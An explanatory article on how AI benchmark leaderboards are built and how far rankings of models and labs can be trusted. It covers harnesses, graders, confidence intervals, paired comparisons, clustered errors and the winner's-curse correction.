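# Benchmark leaderboards and the ranking of AI labs: how far a single score can be trusted

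## What a leaderboard measures and what a rank claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a published table that orders models by score. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of text to answer questions, write code and operate software. Journalists, corporate buyers and the developers themselves often treat the tables as a ranking of companies and conclude that the lab with the top-scoring model "leads" in AI.

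In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, released version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. VentureBeat reported GPT-5.2 "claiming the top spot". *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*, an article in The Decoder, puts GPT-5.2 in first place two sentences after that headline. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes GPT-5.2 as leading near its start and the leaders as "neck-and-neck" at its end. Both descriptions fit the scores, because the scores alone don't show how big a gap has to be to matter.

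The top score is slightly uncertain. The Decoder's chart caption gives GPT-5.2 50 points, and VentureBeat also put the top models at 50 or below. The DeepLearning.AI article gives 51, as did the German magazine Linux-Magazin on 7 January, going by the copy at Ground News (2026). The score was most likely 50 at launch and 51 soon after. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a possible cause. At some point during version 4.0, the company re-anchored the scores of one component test after a revision to deal with rare software failures. Rounding could also explain the difference. GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is one point in some reports and two in others, so the discrepancy is as large as the smaller reported lead.

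All three labs could point to a first place on some table at the time. On version 3.0 of the same index, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first at 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to the small news site Aigazine. Artificial Analysis then replaced three tests and changed the weights, and Gemini fell to third. VentureBeat noted that Gemini 3 still topped much of LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and that Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

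### From a question to a row in the table

One of the ten tests in January was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Here is an invented question in the same format, though far easier than the real ones. A sealed, rigid container holds an ideal gas. If the temperature rises from 300 to 600 kelvin, does the pressure (A) halve, (B) stay the same, (C) double or (D) quadruple?

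According to Artificial Analysis, its software then puts the question into a prompt that is the same for every model and asks for a final line such as "Answer: C". It sends the prompt to the model over the internet, retrying up to 30 times if the connection fails. A script searches the reply for the letter after the word "Answer". If it finds none, it tries other patterns, such as "C is the correct answer". It uses the last match, in case the model corrected itself. The model gets 1 for the question if the letter matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, whatever its reasoning.

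A model's score on the benchmark is the average of those ones and zeros over all questions and any repeat runs. Evaluators call this measure pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt. An index then takes a weighted average of scores from several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPQA Diamond a weight of 6% in the June 2026 version of its index, so a gain of ten percentage points on GPQA would have raised a model's total by 0.6 points. The company then sorts the models by total and gives each one a row, which typically lists the rank, the developer, the model with its setting, the score, sometimes a margin of error, and a release date.

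The harness is everything around the model in this procedure: the prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and limits. A multiple-choice question needs little of this, but a task that requires the model to act needs much more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a coding task in which the model has to fix a login system that wrongly accepts an empty password. The model can find the relevant files, edit them and run tests only through tools that the harness supplies. Another program, the grader, then checks that the repaired system rejects an empty password. SWE-bench Verified similarly uses real fault reports from popular Python projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. Anthropic says of such tests that "we're evaluating the harness and the model working together", but the table usually lists only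 the model's name and setting.

Many tasks have neither an answer key nor a program that can check the result, so evaluators often use another language model as the grader. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, "often by an LLM", as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities, because it is cheap to scale and treats different models consistently. But a consistent grader can still favour some models over others. One of the new tests in January, GDPval-AA, asked models to produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams like those professionals make. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models ranked in the table, judged which of two submissions was better. Artificial Analysis later moved to a panel of three judges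 from different labs.

A grader can also apply its rule correctly and still misjudge the work. Anthropic reports that a benchmark failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a simulated flight-booking problem after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution did.

### Where rankings come from

The first table to appear is usually the one in a lab's own launch post. The lab picks the tests, runs its own model and decides which rivals to include. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 beat or tied industry professionals on 70.9% of tasks, a figure VentureBeat repeats with attribution. The tasks come from GDPval, a test OpenAI designed. A lab knows better than anyone how to get good work out of its model, so such figures can fairly show the model at its best. But they are a poor basis for ranking labs, because each lab chooses which figures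 to report.

Independent evaluators run fixed tests on everybody's models under one set of rules. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, reports such results from ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test that counts a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% at $11.65 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% at $1.47, so which model is better depends on whether cost matters to the reader.

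Rules also differ between evaluators. Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, with the same tasks as its maker, Surge AI. But it gives the documents to the model in a different form and uses a different judge, and it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The US standards agency NIST wrote in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". In July it launched its own testing programme. NIST keeps the test data away from developers and is starting with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

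"Independent" here means only that someone other than the lab runs the test. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and launch support to AI labs. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, has invested in Artificial Analysis, as the DeepLearning.AI article discloses. Neither fact shows that any score is wrong.

Voting sites do not use an answer key. On Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a request, sees two answers without the models' names and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings corresponds to the chance that one beats the other. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that in the coding section, Claude Opus 4.6 once had a rating of 1567 and the Chinese model GLM-5 had 1449, sixth overall. The votes record people's preferences between two answers shown side by side, which overlap with correctness but are not the same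 thing.

A composite index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combines several benchmarks into one figure. Version 4.0 gave equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Artificial Analysis has repeatedly revised the tests and weights since then. The index covers a broad range of abilities, but very different models can get the same total. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) breaks index scores into their parts. In his November 2026 data, Mistral Large 4, from the French lab Mistral, scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. A law office and a physics department would therefore have good reason to interpret its total differently.

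### Four claims inside "lab X leads"

All four kinds of ranking produce an ordered list of models, and it takes several inferences to get from that list to a claim about a company, such as "OpenAI leads". *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) analyses such chains of inference using the "argument-based" view of validity, which comes from educational testing and is associated with the measurement theorist Michael Kane. On that view, validity is judged for a particular interpretation of a score, not for the test in general. The interpretation rests on a series of steps, each of which needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence at another.

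Reynolds adds that even well-supported steps may not combine into a sound argument, because each step may study something different. One study might test a bare model on legal questions that come with the relevant text, and another might test memos that lawyers have reviewed. Both are about "legal work", but the result of the first can't serve as a premise for the second. Reynolds cites a real case that shows the risk. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

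Anyone who goes from the January table to "OpenAI leads" accepts four claims. The sections that follow test them in this order.

1. The score is precise enough to support the order. A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so every score contains some chance error (the standard error is its typical size). Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for its index, VentureBeat reports, on the basis of more than ten repeat runs of certain models. A confidence interval is a range built so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repetitions, here 95%. Repeat runs capture a model's inconsistency on the same questions. They leave open how it would do on other questions of the same kind. Close finishes are common, too: in July 2026 the top three models again came from three labs and lay within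 three points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

2. The score reflects the model, and not the test settings or preparation for the test. On version 3.0 of the index GPT-5.2 had 73 points at its highest reasoning setting and 67 at medium, by Aigazine's figures, so one model could fill two quite different rows. The grading matters as well. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its graders and part of its test material in August, most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, gained 2.7, which is more than the whole distance from first to third in the launch figures of January. Preparation is harder to see from outside. Test questions may have found their way into a model's training data (contamination), or a lab may have tuned the model toward the kinds of question it expected.

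3. The test stands for wider ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the critical literature, reports that many benchmarks have no clear definition of what they claim to measure, and without one nobody can check whether they measure it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a related point about tests of AI agents: a score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability, because someone would first have to establish that the grading rule captures that capability. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index "may not apply directly to every use case" while calling it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric in existence. Those two statements are compatible. The best available summary of a model can still be a poor guide to a particular job.

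4. The model stands for the lab. A rank covers only the models that the evaluator has tested so far. In February 2026 The Decoder, in *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called Anthropic's model first "at least until" the evaluator had finished with OpenAI's newest one. Nor does a place in the table mean that anyone can use the model. In June Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA, by then the most heavily weighted test in the index, with a note from Artificial Analysis that it was "not currently available for use". And a lab may have a stronger model that it has shown to no outside tester, in which case the table understates its position by an amount that outsiders cannot work out.

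## When a gap between two scores is a real difference

Suppose a benchmark has 500 programming tasks, as SWE-bench Verified does. If model A solves 397 of them (79.4%) and model B solves 393 (78.6%), A ranks above B by 0.8 points. But B might have finished ahead if the benchmark's makers had picked 500 other tasks of the same kind, or if the evaluator had run both models again. The lead is good evidence that A is the better model only if such a reversal would have been unlikely.

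Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to judge whether a gap between two scores is a real difference. He treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. A model's average score over the whole pool is unknown, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that average. The standard error is the typical distance between the two.

The formula is short for a test that marks every task 1 or 0. If a model passes a random task from the pool with probability p, a single result has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

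SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With scores near 79% on 500 tasks, each model's standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so model A's interval runs from about 76% to 83% and model B's from about 75% to 82%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

The gap between A and B is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. For someone who knows only the two scores, the standard error of the gap is √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²), or 2.6 points, which is more than three times A's lead.

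### Comparing the models task by task

That calculation ignores the fact that both models did the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores and leaves the gap more or less alone. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison: subtract B's result from A's on each task, then work out the standard error of the average difference. The same number comes from this formula, where r is the correlation between the two models' results:

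SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

If r is 0.7, the standard error of the gap falls from 2.6 points to 1.4. The 95% interval for A's lead then runs from −2.0 to +3.6 points, so the results are compatible with B being two points better.

A correlation of 0.7 here means that the models' results differ on about 50 of the 500 tasks: A alone solves 27 and B alone solves 23. On the other 450, both pass or both fail, so those tasks favour neither model. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 would be like a coin toss, and 50 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 27 to 23 about two times in three. McNemar's test is based on this count. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark on which models write software tests, includes it for comparing pairs among its 14 models.

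The value of 0.7 is a generous assumption. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes Miller's paper, puts the correlation between frontier models on popular benchmarks at 0.3 to 0.7.

A difference can also be real and go undetected. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed is:

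n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

Here d is the gap to detect and v is the variance of the task-by-task differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. This is what the formula gives for two models that score near 79%:

| Correlation between the models | Standard error of the gap, 500 tasks | Gap that 500 tasks detect with 80% power | Tasks needed to detect a 1-point gap |
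|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 points | 7.2 points | 26,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 points | 6.0 points | 18,200 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 5.1 points | 13,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points | 7,800 |

So even in the best case, A would have to be about 4 points better than B for a 500-task benchmark to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take about 7,800 tasks, more than 15 times as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

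### Repeated runs and related tasks

The example gives each model one try per task. Miller splits the variance of such a result into two parts: V comes from the choice of tasks, and W comes from the model's inconsistency on the same task. If the evaluator runs each task K times and averages the results, the standard error becomes:

SE = √((V + W/K)/n)

Running each task more than once shrinks only the second part. Suppose a model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

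Artificial Analysis runs each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf five times, for 500 attempts per model. The resulting score is more precise than one from a single attempt at each task, but less precise than one from 500 different tasks, so counting every attempt as a separate task overstates its precision.

Miller advises against trying to remove the inconsistency by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At zero temperature, on a true/false test, a question the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. This moves the noise from W into V, where repeats can't reduce it, and in Miller's example it triples V.

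Miller also finds that with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. But he uses 1/9 for a variance that should be 1/12 under his own assumptions. With the correct value, the gaps are about 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects his estimate that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions when run-to-run variation is zero, which should be about 730. His general advice still holds, since most benchmarks have fewer questions than that.

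All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent of each other. In many benchmarks they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

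The sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions within a group, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions, and s̄ is the average score. When a model tends to pass or fail whole groups, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction raised an Anthropic model's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the benchmark.

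Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants. A small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the draws when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

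Programming tasks are much less alike than variants of one maths problem. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found that differences between projects accounted for only about 3.4% of the variance in a typical submission's results. But with many tasks per project, even this small share can increase the standard error noticeably. If the score is meant to generalise to other projects, the textbook formula for 500 tasks spread evenly over 12 projects gives a standard error about one and a half times the simple one. For model A, that would be about 2.8 points instead of 1.8. Some of this increase would cancel out in a paired comparison with B.

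The correction is unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects and built intervals by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, also has few groups. Its 91 tasks belong to four business scenarios, and the tasks within a scenario share files and context.

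### An 8.5-point lead on 66 tasks

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in which models do complex jobs through a computer's command line. Anthropic reported 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This 8.5-point lead looks decisive next to the 0.8-point gap in the first example.

Neither percentage is a whole number of tasks out of 66, so both are presumably averages over several runs. Five runs per task would fit (219 and 191 passes in 330 attempts), and fewer than five could not produce 66.4%. Without the results for individual tasks, we can only put bounds on the error. The standard errors are largest, at 5.8 points for Opus and 6.1 for Astra, if each model always passes or always fails a given task, because repeated runs then add no information. They are smallest, at 2.6 and 2.7 points, if every task is equally hard, because all 330 attempts then count as independent.

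If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is between 3.8 and 8.4 points. Opus's lead is well outside what chance would usually produce if the standard error is 3.8 points, but at 8.4 points the lead is only about one standard error, which chance often produces.

Task-level results would narrow this down. If difficulty is again spread evenly and the two models' underlying pass rates have a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error would be 7.9 points with one run per task, 4.8 with five, and 3.6 with an unlimited number. With five runs, the 95% interval for the lead would be about −1 to +18 points, and the benchmark would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were about 13 points or more. If the correlation were 0.7, the five-run interval would just exclude zero. Opus is probably ahead on tasks like these, but whether its lead is statistically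 significant depends on the correlation, which nobody can calculate from the two percentages.

Smaller gaps on the same test are very weak evidence of a real difference. In a late November 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The company runs each task three times, and the scores are consistent with 133, 129 and 127 passes in 198 attempts, a difference of six passes between first and third place.

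A modest number of tasks can be enough to show a real difference between models when the grading is finer. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, scores models by the grading criteria they meet and compares each pair on 156 to 160 tasks. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 34 of its 36 gaps were statistically significant. The 3.8-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 was barely significant. The 1.2-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol was not significant, with an interval from −2.9 to +5.1.

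### Where the usual formula breaks down

Small benchmarks are common because good tasks are expensive. In version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, tests with fewer than 150 tasks carry 70% of the weight. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable at this size. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The 1.96 used in those intervals comes from that curve, which can be a poor approximation when there are few results.

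The failure is easiest to see near the top of the scale. A model that passes 64 of 66 tasks gets an interval from 92.8% to 101.1%, although no score can exceed 100%. If the model passes all 66, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail a task.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulations, where they knew the true pass rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. Miller's clustered formula for grouped questions also failed on small sets, as did the usual formula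 for paired comparisons.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the usual interval with either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains the true pass rates under which the observed score would not be surprising, with the standard error calculated separately for each candidate rate. For 64 passes out of 66, it runs from 89.6% to 99.2%. The Bayesian method starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S passes in N tasks, this gives a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, whose middle 95% is the interval. For comparing two models, they prefer Bayesian methods, which also give a direct probability that one model is better.

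They concede that the usual method works when its assumptions hold, and they decline to name an exact number of tasks at which it becomes safe. For scores in the middle of the range, switching to Wilson's formula makes a fairly small difference. If a model passes 44 of 66 tasks, the usual formula gives an interval of 55.3% to 78.0%, and Wilson's gives 54.7% to 76.8%. Missing the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5% is a real fault, but a minor one compared with that of Qiu's intervals, which missed about half the time because they were calculated without accounting for related questions.

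### Reading error bars

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% error bars overlap, so people are too strict when they read overlapping bars as a tie, as they tend to do. If two independent scores have the same standard error, their 95% bars touch when the gap is 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that 95% bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, which means that two equally good models would show a gap that large only about six times in a thousand.

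When models attempt the same tasks, an even smaller gap is usually enough to show a real difference. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt 100 software tasks five times each in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% (±3.7 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% (±4.3 points). These ranges overlap, but the paired interval for Fable's lead is 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero.

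Two 95% intervals that don't overlap show a real difference, at least when there is only one comparison to make. If the intervals are ordinary symmetric ones, a paired test will also find the difference, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the two standard errors added together. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a paper on systems that identify which meaning of a word a writer intended, claims, however, that a paired test can fail to separate such systems. XREPOTEST treats its leading models as distinguishable when their intervals don't overlap, which is safe but misses some real differences.

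Many charts use error bars of one standard error, which are about half as long as 95% confidence intervals. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but Arawjo argues that readers treat it as close to certain. He suggests doubling the bars by eye. When the one-standard-error bars of two independent scores just touch, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

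If the two models' paired results have a correlation of about 0.5 or more, one-standard-error bars that don't overlap do indicate a real difference. But the chart doesn't show the correlation, so a reader can't tell whether this condition holds.

### Is a benchmark a sample at all?

SWE-bench Verified is a fixed list of 500 tasks, not a random sample from a pool, and every model faces the same list. Model A solved 397 of the tasks and model B solved 393, so A did better on those tasks on that occasion, and that claim needs no error bar. A sceptic could object on these grounds that none of the reasoning above applies to benchmarks.

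Claude Opus 5.5 came first on ExpertCrowd-SWE with 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 63.7%. When comparing the models on only these 100 tasks, the only uncertainty is the variation between runs, which was 1.9 points either way for Opus and 1.5 for Astra. A rough calculation from those margins puts Opus's lead between 1 and 6 points, so Opus would very probably win again if someone reran both models on the same tasks.

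The same lead looks weaker as evidence about software engineering in general. When Vrdoljak and colleagues resampled the tasks, its paired interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7 points. Opus did better on 53 tasks and Astra on 41, with six ties, and the correlation between their task scores was only 0.42. Across all seven models, the intervals that allow for the choice of tasks were two to ten times as wide as those that allow only for repeat runs. The margin Artificial Analysis gives for its January index allows only for repeat runs.

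Almost everyone who cites a leaderboard is making a claim about more than the tasks on it. A company that buys a coding model, for example, wants it to work on the company's own code, which isn't among those tasks. The tasks can also change. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the new version removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20 others, so a claim that held only for the old tasks would have gone out of date.

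The sceptic is right that the tasks are not a random sample, but this weakens the wider claim. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks because current frontier models did poorly on them, and only 17 engineers wrote them. Selection like this can favour one model. The standard error doesn't account for that, or for wrong answer keys and differences between harnesses, so it is best read as the minimum uncertainty in any claim beyond the list.

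### Who published error bars in 2026

In *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Arawjo says these methods have been adopted unevenly. He cites a finding that 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran a statistical test. In the month before he wrote, he had noticed developers reporting more error bars, but these were mostly standard errors and often weren't clearly labeled.

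Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. Anthropic labelled some of its error bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" but did not state what they represented. Taken literally, resampling within problems keeps the list of problems fixed, so the error bars would show only the variation between runs.

Some independent evaluators were clearer. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, was the only organisation Arawjo had found that drew 95% intervals as its error bars. Epoch AI publishes lower and upper confidence limits for the scores in its capabilities index. Artificial Analysis shows 95% intervals for its image and video rankings but gives no margin for the top three scores in its summary of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results. Scale AI prints a plus-or-minus figure on its leaderboard, labelled only as a "range".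 ExpertCrowd-SWE's public leaderboard uses the wider intervals, which allow for the choice of tasks.

Sites that report the same benchmark differ in whether they print margins of error. On 1 October, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which gives no margins, put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%. That version has 89 tasks, and the scores are consistent with 234 and 233 passes in 267 attempts, a lead of one pass. The official leaderboard, run by Terminal-Bench, prints margins. It lists GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program at 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code at 83.1% ± 2.0. Vrdoljak and colleagues class Terminal-Bench's intervals as run-to-run, so these margins would reflect how much scores vary when the same 89 tasks are run again, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

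## Ties, first places and the order of a whole table

The formulas for a gap between two scores assume that somebody picked the two models before seeing the results. Leaderboard readers pick the top model after seeing the sorted table, and the sorting adds its own error.

Suppose ten equally good models, each with a true pass rate of 78%, take a 500-task benchmark. Each score has a standard error of about 1.85 points, so some models score above 78% and others below, and the luckiest one comes first. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, above the true rate, which gives the winner a score of almost 81%. The lowest score is on average the same distance below the true rate, so the ten models are spread over nearly six points.

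In practice the errors are correlated, because an easy set of tasks helps every model. With a correlation of 0.7, 70% of the variance raises or lowers all the scores together, and only the other 30% affects the order. The winner's expected excess is multiplied by √0.3, which reduces it to about 1.6 points. The winner still leads the runner-up by half a point on average, even though the two are equally good. With a hundred equal models instead of ten, the excess would be about 2.5 points.

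The top score among many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true performance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder is often the company that most overestimated the oil. A model chosen before the scores are known has no such bias in its score. The curse doesn't require cheating or leaked questions, so keeping a test private does not remove it. It also inflates the result when a lab tries several private variants of a model and publishes the best, a practice that matters most on voting sites.

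### Measuring the winner's luck

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much of a top score is luck. Their method needs the result of every entry on every task, and it works like this:

1. Draw a random set of m tasks from the benchmark's N tasks, with replacement, so that a task can come up more than once. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a 500-task benchmark. Each task brings the results of all entries with it, which preserves the correlations between them.
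2. Rank all the entries again on this draw.
3. Take the entry that came first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw. The difference is the luck that helped it win this time.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a small draw is noisier than the full benchmark.

The result is the correction for first place. The same steps give corrections for second place, third place and so on. Each correction therefore applies to a position in the table, not to a particular model. For SWE-bench Verified, the first-place correction is 1.12 points. Since the multiplier there is 0.73, the winners of the draws must have beaten their own full scores by about 1.5 points on average.

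The draws are smaller than the benchmark because full-size draws reproduce the observed gaps too closely, and part of each gap is luck. In a smaller draw, the chance error is large compared with the gaps between models with similar scores, so those models swap places about as often as equally good models would. Xu and colleagues checked this on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true pass rates. The winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average. Their correction reduced the error to 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 when they used full-size draws.

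The 5,000 rankings also show how certain each entry's rank is. The share of draws in which an entry comes first, second and so on gives its rank probabilities. Cutting off the lowest and highest 10% of its ranks leaves a rank interval, the range of positions the entry could plausibly hold if the tasks were redrawn. Xu and colleagues then use these intervals to group entries into tiers, within which the data can't settle the order. They work down the table from the top, and an entry joins the current tier if at least one position lies in its interval and in the intervals of all the entries already there. Otherwise it starts a new tier. Requiring a shared position prevents a chain of overlapping neighbours from merging the whole table into a single tier.

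### Two leaders at 79.2%

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 27 February 2026, which had 173 entries. An entry on this leaderboard is a model together with the agent software that runs it. These are five of the top seven:

| Place | Agent software and model | Score | Corrected score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE, Claude Opus 4.5 (medium) | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
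| 1–2 | Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–16 |

The two leaders each get a correction of 0.9 points, the average of the corrections for first and second place. After correction, their lead over the third entry falls from 0.4 points to 0.1. The leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws and the third entry in 26.4%, so the three are almost equally likely to be first. The leading tier has 13 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth.

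Both leaders run Claude Opus 4.5, so the tie at the top is between two pieces of agent software. A third entry runs the same model at a higher reasoning setting and scores 2.4 points lower. The order of this table is a weaker guide to which lab has the best model than the numbering suggests. The tasks also have faults, which OpenAI audited in 2026.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only when their lead exceeds this estimate. That threshold is low, because the estimate is a correction for a single score rather than a test of the gap between two. Even if two entries' results have a correlation of 0.7, a lead on 500 tasks must be about 2.8 points to be statistically significant. The 0.9-point estimate also comes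 from the February 2026 table, and inflation may have been different when there were fewer entries.

### How far the correction can be trusted

The audit covers 14 benchmarks. The correction for the leader runs from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeds one point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, the leading tier has more than one entry. This is a selection:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in leading tier |
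|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

Some of these tables date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show who leads today. The inflation depends on the number of tasks and how crowded the top of the table is. The two 50-task tests have the largest corrections. But the pooled LiveBench table, with 318 tasks, has a smaller correction than AlpacaEval 2, with 805, because its leader was far enough ahead to come first in 99% of the draws. For a crowded table, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Reducing it to half a point on SWE-bench Verified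 would take roughly 2,500 tasks.

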